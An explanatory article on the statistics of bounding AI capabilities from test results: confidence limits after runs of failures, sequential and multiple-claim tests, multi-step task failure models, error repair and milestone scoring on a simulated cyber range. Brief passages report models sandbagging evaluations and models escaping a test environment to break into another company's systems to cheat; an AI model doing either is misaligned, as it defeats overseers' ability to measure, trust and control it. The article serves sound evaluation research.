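# Measuring AI systems whose performance may grow non-linearly: what tests can and cannot bound

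## What it means to put a limit on a system's capabilities

Capability evaluation is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to establish what an AI system can and cannot do. Evaluators give a system tasks, such as answering exam questions, repairing software or breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. One success is enough to show that a system can do a particular task. Showing that it cannot do something is much harder, because the evaluator has to make a claim about untested attempts, including those with tools the system was not given. That claim is even harder to support when small changes in the test conditions produce large changes in the result.

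### Tests, scaffolds and thresholds

Most evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. Evaluators use them to compare systems. A test battery is a collection of tests, each designed to measure a different trait, that produces a profile instead of a single score. For example, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 multiple-choice items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with one set of items for each of 28 behavioural tendencies, such as risk aversion.

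Evaluators rarely test a model by itself. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and a system is that model together with the software around it. Software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns is called a scaffold, or harness. Inside a scaffold, a model can open a file, run a command, read the error message and try again. An agent is a system that works this way towards a goal with little human supervision. The same model can score very differently in two scaffolds, so a score applies to the combination of model and scaffold. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the access method, configuration settings, auxiliary tools and computing budget among the background conditions of an evaluation.

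A threshold is the level of a capability at which a developer or regulator must act, for instance by adding safeguards. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction for policymakers from a Washington think tank, describes it as a gate, the point past which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Whether a model reaches that point depends on the actor as well as the model, because a model that leaves a novice far from able to cause the harm may give a well-equipped laboratory the last thing it needs.

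### Why governments and developers want an upper limit

When safeguards depend on capability thresholds, developers need to assess what their systems cannot do. A developer that has promised extra safeguards above a certain level needs some reason to think a system is below that level before releasing it without them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents containing such promises in 2025, and companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. Carro and colleagues point out that several of the main provisions of the European Union's AI Act incorporate benchmarks.

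The reasoning behind such a decision usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety cases often depend on the premise that if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm by using that capability. This premise treats a test result as an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

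Results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be once people use it, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Tests often make a system look better than it is, because benchmark questions leak into training data and multiple-choice formats leave room for shortcuts. Success at a written task may also not carry over to practical work. In one biology study that CSIS cites, for example, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work itself.

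Tests can also miss problems. Researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on selected examples) to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. For anyone who wants an upper limit, a missed problem is more worrying than an inflated score, which leads at worst to needless caution. Bengio and colleagues note that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. Consistent evaluation practices are also "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the US standards agency, requests comments on draft guidance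 by March 2026.

### Capability, observed performance and tendency

A capability is what a system can do under the best conditions that someone could realistically give it. Observed performance is what the system did under the conditions of one test. Evaluators have to infer the capability from observed performance.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the inference explicit. They treat a capability as a latent property, one that nobody observes directly and that explains success across many tasks. Their starting point is a standard model from the theory of examinations, in which the probability of success on a task is

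P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. When capability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. With a set to 1, it succeeds in about 5% of attempts when difficulty exceeds capability by 3 units, and in about 1% when the excess is 4.6 units. The probability of success never reaches zero, however large the excess. On this model, "the system cannot do it" therefore means that the system does it too rarely to matter, and someone has to decide what rate is low enough to count.

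Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), and any system capable of multiplication can find it. But a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both fail the item even though they can do the arithmetic.

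The distinction between inability and tendency matters for upper limits because either can cause a model to fail a test, and the score is the same. A model that reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks will score zero on a test of cyberattacks, whatever its skill. Researchers have also observed sandbagging in experiments, in which a model performs below its capabilities on an evaluation, possibly in a way that would spare it further scrutiny or restrictions.

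An average score can hide how a system's successes are spread over the tasks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with ten tasks and several attempts at each. Suppose there are four attempts per task. A steady model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. An erratic model solves nine tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. Both can finish with 24 successes in 40 attempts, a pass rate of 60%, yet the steady model has shown that it can do six of the tasks and the erratic model has shown that it can do nine. An evaluator looking for the limit of what a system can do should therefore count the tasks it solved at least once.

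### What one success proves and what one failure proves

Barnett and Thiergart argue that when a system completes a task, the result conclusively establishes that the capability is present. The success sets a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure does not set an upper bound, because it shows only that the system failed on that attempt, with that prompt, scaffold and budget.

In the original version of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model into a new scaffold without retraining it. The model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. The original 5% was a correct lower bound on the model's capability, but as an upper bound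 it was too low by a factor of twenty.

Elicitation is the work of getting a system to perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best performance anyone could have obtained. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is well known that tests set only a lower bound on capability, and adds that a claim that a model cannot do a task is only as credible as the effort made to elicit that ability. Researchers still dispute whether enough effort could ever justify an upper bound.

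One success proves a capability only if the success is genuine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A high score obtained this way does prove a capability, but not the one the test was meant to measure. A success can also be due to luck. To exclude lucky guesses, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes the reasoning of language models, counts a task as feasible for a model only if the probability of success exceeds zero by a set margin. Even a genuine success in one setting does not establish how well the system would do in another. A system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions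 from that set, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that real tasks do not come from standard sets, and that performance on them may be considerably higher.

### Four ways in which performance can be non-linear

A relation is linear when equal increases in the input produce equal increases in the output. AI performance is often non-linear in at least four respects. If it were linear, an evaluator who tested under slightly less than the best conditions would get a result that was slightly too low, and she could correct it by adding a small margin.

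- The number of steps in a task. If one mistake ruins the whole, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task about once in 100 attempts, while a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about 12 times in 100.

- The resources used at run time, meaning attempts, agents working together, and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A user whose system succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success if he makes 100 independent attempts.

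- The size of the trained model. An ability is called emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nothing in the smaller models' results predicted its arrival, as when every model in a series fails at a kind of sum until the largest gets most of them right.

- Calendar time, when progress feeds on itself. If AI systems help to build their successors, so that one generation takes twelve months, the next six and the one after that three, then three generations arrive within 21 months, where a steady pace would have produced one.

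The evidence for the four is uneven. The figures for steps and attempts are arithmetic, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. Researchers have recorded sudden jumps in performance as models get larger, but Bengio and colleagues report disagreement about how unpredictable these jumps are. In their example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, so the change came from the prompt as well as the model. Experts also disagree about how much AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors.

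The four can act together. For example, extra attempts at a step raise its success rate, and the gain multiplies over all the steps that follow.

### An example: 300 failures in 300 attempts

Suppose an evaluator must determine whether a system can complete a 20-step task, such as breaking into a practice network built to resemble a company's, in more than 1% of attempts. The developer might have promised stricter safeguards above that rate. The evaluator has run the system on the task 300 times, and it has failed every time.

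Her observed success rate is zero, but the question is whether the true rate is above or below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, 300 attempts would produce three successes on average, so getting none is some evidence that the rate is lower. A success on the next attempt would prove that the system can do the task, but not that it had crossed the 1% threshold, because one success in 301 attempts is a rate of about 0.3%.

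The evaluator made all 300 attempts with the same model, scaffold, instruction wording and token limit. In each attempt, a single agent worked on the task with no memory of earlier attempts. The evaluator also assumed that the scoring was correct and that the system was not deliberately underperforming. Someone with a better scaffold, a budget for 10,000 attempts or next year's model would face different odds, which her 300 failures do not measure.

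Her record also doesn't show how far the system got in each attempt, so it would be the same whether the system failed at step 2 every time or got as far as step 19.

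## State the claim and work out how many trials it needs

Since a success rate can be tiny without being zero, an evaluator has to replace "the system cannot do it" with a narrower claim. She has to specify a success rate that the system stays below (written p0), the population of tasks it applies to, the conditions of the attempts, and the confidence level. The evaluator with 300 failures might write, "On this practice network, with this model, scaffold, prompt and token limit, the system completes the 20-step task in fewer than 1% of attempts, at 95% confidence."

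She should write this down before the first attempt. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds while they design a test, so that nobody debates the thresholds during testing. Someone who chooses p0 afterwards can always find a value that the results support. For example, if the money runs out after 100 failed attempts, the results support a limit of 3%, and 3% may start to look acceptable.

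*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026 workshop listing) treats such a claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the true rate is p0 or higher, then asks whether the results are improbable enough to reject that assumption. Most experiments start from the opposite assumption, that there is no effect, and a small experiment will often fail to reject it even when an effect exists. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI helps people do harm, advises against treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. It recommends equivalence tests, which require researchers to show that the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

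### What an unbroken run of failures proves

Suppose the system succeeds with probability p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds on another. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of 300 failures in 300 attempts is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If p is higher, that chance is lower.

The 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have a chance of exactly 5%:

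(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 failures, U is 0.994%, just low enough for the evaluator to claim a rate below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. A limit of 1% takes at least 299 trials without a harmful output, and 0.1% takes 2,995. Each further tenfold cut in the limit takes about ten times as many trials.

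U is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small rates, the logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, when some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their endoscopic operations.

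The 95% describes the method, not this particular system. If evaluators made 300 attempts with each of many systems whose true success rate was exactly 1%, about one system in twenty would fail every time, and the evaluators would wrongly clear it. To state the probability that this system's rate is below 1%, the evaluator also has to say what she believed before the test. If she considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, she can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.990%, almost the same figure. If she had good reason to expect a capable system, she should be less sure.

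The 95% is also only a convention. Kaur bases the standard of evidence on how bad each error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and that releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator then needs 915 trials without a harmful output.

### What the bound leaves open

A success rate just under 1% is low only for someone who makes a few attempts. At a rate of exactly 1%, only about one in 23,000 series of 1,000 attempts would contain no success. The evaluator's 300 failures are therefore compatible with a system that would almost certainly succeed at least once for an attacker who made 1,000 attempts.

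Even 300 attempts without a success give little assurance about the next 300. The upper bound U is defined as the success rate at which n attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. With n = 300, the evaluator can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of a success in another 300 attempts is no more than 95%.

If she cares about the risk over 1,000 attempts, she can claim that the chance of any success in that many is below 5%. That requires (1 − p)^1000 to exceed 0.95, so p must be under about 0.00513%, or one success in 19,500 attempts. To support a limit that low, she needs about 58,400 failures in a row. At $10 an attempt, the test's cost rises from $3,000 to $584,000.

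The same ratio holds for any number of attempts, so the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker might make. Even the much weaker claim that the attacker is more likely to fail than succeed requires 4.3 failures per attempt.

### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it will support a claim that is true. Suppose the system's true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. A series of 300 attempts would then contain no success 74% of the time. The other 26% of the time, the evaluator would see at least one success and could not make her claim, even though it is true. If the true rate were 0.5%, half the limit, the test's power would fall to 22%. In related advice, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that confidence in safety arguments based on a system's inability should fall as test results approach the threshold.

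A plan that allows one success has more power, but it needs more attempts. One success in 300 attempts raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so an evaluator who decides beforehand to allow one success needs 473 attempts to support the 1% limit. The plan's power is then 92% if the true rate is 0.1%, and 32% if it is 0.5%.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between models. A test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, has a 23% chance of detecting that drop, though it is large enough to support an upper limit of 1% on a single model's rate.

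Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, though this does not show that the capabilities were present. For example, 50 attempts cannot support a limit of 1%, because even if all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%.

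### Looking at the results before the test is over

These figures hold only if the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance. Suppose she plans 300, sees one success, and continues to 473 because one success in 473 would also have supported her claim. A system with a true success rate of 1% can now pass with either no successes in 300 attempts or one in 473, so the chance that she wrongly clears it rises from 4.9% to 7.5%. The chance rises further if she extends the test again in the same way. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary significance test indefinitely is certain to reject a true assumption eventually.

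Sequential tests let the evaluator check the results after every attempt. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses, here success rates of 1% and 0.1%. She keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each attempt, she multiplies it by the probability of that result at the lower rate, divided by its probability at the higher rate. A failure multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

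She may claim a rate below 1% once the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often she checks it or when she stops. If every attempt fails, the score reaches 20 at the 332nd attempt. After 300 straight failures the score is about 15, so under this rule she would need 32 more. Each success raises the number of failures she needs by about 254.

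When no attempt succeeds, the sequential test takes more attempts than the fixed test's 299, but it has much more power because a success delays the claim without ruling it out. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 445 attempts on average. A fixed test with 97% power needs 628 attempts and allows two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that an SPRT needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

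### Claims about several capabilities

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability. Suppose an evaluator tests for ten, with a 5% risk of error on each, and the system is exactly at the limit on all of them. If the tests are independent, she has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing the system on at least one.

If she wants to publish ten claims of absence and keep the risk of any false one below 5%, she has to correct for the number of claims. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among them, so each test is allowed a 0.5% risk of error and needs 528 failures instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which ranks the results by strength and applies the full Bonferroni threshold only to the strongest.

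She needs no correction for multiple tests if she makes a single claim, that all ten capabilities are below their limits, and makes it only if every test passes. If the claim is false, at least one capability is at or above its limit. She would make the claim wrongly only if that capability passed its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, requiring every test to pass reduces power. If the true rate is 0.1% for each capability and she makes 300 attempts at each, a single test passes 74% of the time, but all ten pass only about 5% of the time.

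This advice applies when researchers test for the absence of a harmful effect, because a strict correction such as Bonferroni then makes it harder to conclude that the effect is absent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that such corrections can hide real risks, but that concern applies to tests for the presence of a harmful effect, which the correction makes harder to detect.

### Error bars for small test sets

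Many evaluations produce a score instead of a run of failures, and the score needs an error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a system gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A score of 60% is therefore uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way if the test has 1,000 questions, and by about 21 points if it has 20.

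The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the method breaks down on small tests. The clearest failure, and the most important for upper limits, occurs when a system gets every question wrong. Then s and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the evaluator were certain that the system could never succeed. In simulations where the true success rate was known, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 questions.

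Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that are easy to compute, the Wilson interval (an older formula that does not shrink to zero width when there are no successes) and Bayesian intervals. They consider exact intervals, the family that includes the zero-success bound, wider than necessary. But when setting an upper limit on a dangerous capability, it is safer for the interval to be too wide than too narrow. Their examples of small tests include a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a benchmark built from 75 data-science contests. If a system failed every item, the zero-success bound would still be 18% on the first and 3.9% on the second.

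Miller also warns about questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

### Assumptions that more trials cannot repair

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent, that the tasks come from the population named in the claim, and that the system stays the same. More trials reduce random error but not errors that every trial shares.

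Trials that resemble each other break the assumption of independence. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

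A standard formula from survey research gives the size of the loss. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten groups and a correlation of 0.1, 300 tasks carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and 3,000 tasks about as much as 97. Adding variants to the same ten groups can't raise the figure above 100, but adding new groups can. Kaur cautions that the formula is an approximation, and that an exact bound needs a statistical model of the correlation itself. Kaur also warns against counting prompts as trials when a tester adapts each one to the last reply, because 100 such prompts from an expert make up a single trial.

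The population of tasks matters just as much. The evaluator in the example made all her attempts on one practice network, so she has 300 trials for a claim about that network but a sample of one for a claim about the share of company networks that the system can break into. For the second claim, the formula gives an upper bound of 95%. Failures on ten randomly chosen networks would lower that bound to 26%, but another 10,000 attempts on the first network would not change it. Even when a bound on the average success rate is sound, the system may still usually succeed on a few of the tasks.

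Barnett and Thiergart warn that real tasks do not come from standard test sets, and Kaur's paper gives a mathematical version of this warning. A system could fail on everything a test is likely to include and succeed on nearly everything the test leaves out, so no limit found on the test applies to real tasks without a further assumption that links the two. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the tests differ from real attacks.

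Zhou and colleagues explain that test cases chosen by deliberately searching for weak points cannot measure average performance. Passing such a search shows general robustness only if the search method would eventually have found any weakness that existed.

A bound also applies only to the system that was tested, so the evaluator has to start counting again from zero after an update or a change of scaffold. More attempts also can't expose sandbagging. If a model fails on purpose whenever it recognises the practice network, it will fail all 58,400 attempts just as it would fail all 300, and the formula will give a tighter but equally wrong limit for the longer run.

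## Test tasks with many steps, where small gains multiply

Because the evaluator recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, she can't tell how close the system is to completing the 20-step task. A small gain at each step could turn many of the system's 300 failures into successes.

### The chain formula

Suppose a task has k steps, the system gets each one right with probability s, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The probability of completing the task is then

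P = s^k

Setting P to one half and solving for k gives ln 0.5 / ln s, the length of task that the system completes half the time.

| Success rate per step | Completes 20 steps | Completes 32 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.001% | 1.9 steps |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.08% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 3.4% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 19% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 72% | 69 steps |

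A system that gets 70% of steps right has a 79% chance of failing all 300 attempts, which fits the evaluator's record well. Its completion rate of 0.08% is far below her limit of 1%. But if its successor gets 90% of steps right, it will complete the task in 12% of attempts, about 150 times the old rate and 12 times the limit.

The limit looks less reassuring when she converts it to a rate per step. A 1% completion rate over 20 steps corresponds to a 79% success rate per step, so any successor with a higher per-step rate will exceed the limit. The same arithmetic is one reason an ability can seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

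### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that the system never repairs a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model for real agents. He used data from METR, a research organisation that times people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

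Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter, though he made no formal statistical comparison. His model assumes a constant risk of failure and predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and Ord put the difference down to noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the data, reports that across models the 80% lengths were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths.

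Ord withdrew his hypothesis of constant risk in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of the METR data had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. This matters for upper limits because a falling risk makes success on long tasks more likely than a constant risk would. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant risk predicts success on 0.1% of ten-hour tasks, while a shape parameter of 0.6 predicts 6%.

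However, the fall may come from the mix of tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half the tasks and 80% on the other half. Its risk of failure per step is constant within each task, but it soon fails most of the hard tasks, so nearly all the attempts that survive 20 steps are at easy ones. The average risk among surviving attempts falls from 10.5% at the first step to 1.3% at the 21st. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither METR's type of curve nor the Weibull curve can rule out a risk that rises within each task, however precise the data.

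Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If two runs nearly always end the same way, tasks of equal length must differ a lot in difficulty, and that variation explains more of the curve's shape. Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs. For the five most capable models in the first release, the results are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In the second release, when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the results were inconclusive for all ten of the most capable models. Even a clear result would have more than one possible explanation, because a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. Settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths.

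### Experiments that control the number of steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task of adjustable length. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

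Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the text it is given. In models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the effect of length largely disappeared, but self-conditioning remained.

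Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the chain formula holds, those lengths correspond to success rates of 99.99% and 99.95% per step. An evaluator who tested single steps would need tens of thousands of trials per model to detect that difference, even though GPT-5 can add five times as many numbers in one turn.

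The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A later experiment suggests that a single per-step rate is too simple even for artificial tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on a task with three components. As the run went on, the models made more errors in recognising duplicate records, processed the current record about as accurately as before, and never made an error on a running counter. Part of the rise in errors came from later steps that required the models to recall records from further back. Their recall over a given distance had not become worse. When the experimenters put irrelevant text before each step, the models made errors on the counter too.

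Newer models still do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of writing code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. Its score fell much less in the Codex CLI scaffold, so the rate of decline depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

### Mistakes that the system repairs

The chain formula ignores self-conditioning, which makes it overestimate success, and repair, which makes it underestimate success. If a system repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from s to s + (1 − s)r.

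In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in records of agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents repaired 725 of them without help, usually within a few steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Suppose a system gets 90% of steps right at the first try. With no repairs, it completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. Its completion rate rises to 33% at the older model's repair rate and to 50% at the newer model's.

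These figures assume that a repaired mistake does no lasting harm, and repair rates from office software may not carry over to other work. Still, a successor could complete four times as many tasks without getting any better at first attempts. A test that scores only first attempts at single steps would miss that entire gain.

Repairing only some errors seems to help little. The agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. One unrepaired error often ruins a task, as the formula assumes, though about a fifth of the runs with unrepaired errors succeeded.

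Repair also depends on what the scaffold shows the agent. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by removing errors from a model's history, but their task had no environment where a mistake could persist. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just stored a wrong value, edited the history, and let another model continue. The second model got 66% of the remaining items right with a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. When they rewrote the history as though the agent had stored the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. A scaffold that summarises a long history can introduce the same kind of falsehood and make a capable model look worse.

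Feedback from the environment probably also helps systems recover from errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without it. An evaluator who removes error messages from a practice environment may therefore make the system much less able to recover.

### Score milestones as well as completion

Since neither assumption holds exactly, the evaluator should run the whole task and record how far each run gets, rather than calculate a completion rate from tests of single steps. Before testing, she splits the task into milestones that a program can check and that every successful route has to pass. After testing, she divides the number of runs that reached each milestone by the number that reached the one before.

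The table shows two invented systems that each failed all 300 attempts at the 20-step task. The first gets 70% of steps right throughout, and the second gets stuck between steps 8 and 12.

| Milestone | Evenly weak system | System with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 72 of 300 (24%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Step 8 | 17 of 72 (24%) | 204 of 240 (85%) |
| Step 12 | 4 of 17 (24%) | 6 of 204 (3%) |
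| Step 16 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Step 20 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 |

The first system would have to improve at almost every step to become dangerous, while the second might need only one new tool or hint. Too few of the second system's runs got past the bottleneck to show how well it would do afterwards, so the evaluator should start extra runs at step 12, with the correct results of the earlier steps already in place. If 10 of 50 such runs finish, then a successor that passes the bottleneck 80% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, will complete the whole task in about 11% of attempts.

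If none of the 50 runs started at step 12 finishes, she can tighten her limit. Only 6 of the 300 full runs reached step 12, so at 97.5% confidence the true rate of reaching it is below about 4.3%. At the same confidence, the rate of finishing from there is below 7.1%. Multiplying the two limits puts the success rate on the whole task below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Reaching the same limit with full runs alone would take about 980 failures in a row. She has to choose step 12 in advance, and the limit holds only if a system placed there does at least as well as one that got there by itself. The placed system has no earlier mistakes of its own to deal with, but the unfamiliar history could hold it back.

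Runs that hit the token limit need separate treatment because they ended before the system had passed or failed the next milestone. Statisticians call these runs censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the standard methods for censored runs: Kaplan–Meier curves and a regression that estimates the risk at each step for the runs that have survived so far. These methods assume that the censored runs would have gone on to do about as well as the others, which is doubtful if the runs that are going worst also use the most tokens.

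### Results on a 32-step practice network

UK AISI uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones for scoring. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs and never finished all 32. With no successes in ten runs, its true completion rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

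The average of 16 steps fits two very different systems. If all the steps are equally hard and a run ends at its first mistake, the average implies a success rate of 95.3% per step and a completion rate of 22%. If every run stopped at the same obstacle after step 16, the completion rate will stay close to zero until a model gets past that obstacle. The record of individual milestones can show which case applies.

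The next model that AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs. The exact 95% interval for its completion rate is about 7% to 65%. Under the equal-steps assumption, an average of 22 steps implies a 97.6% success rate per step and a 46% completion rate, which is within that interval. The implied risk of failure per step was roughly half that of Opus 4.6, enough to double the predicted completion rate.

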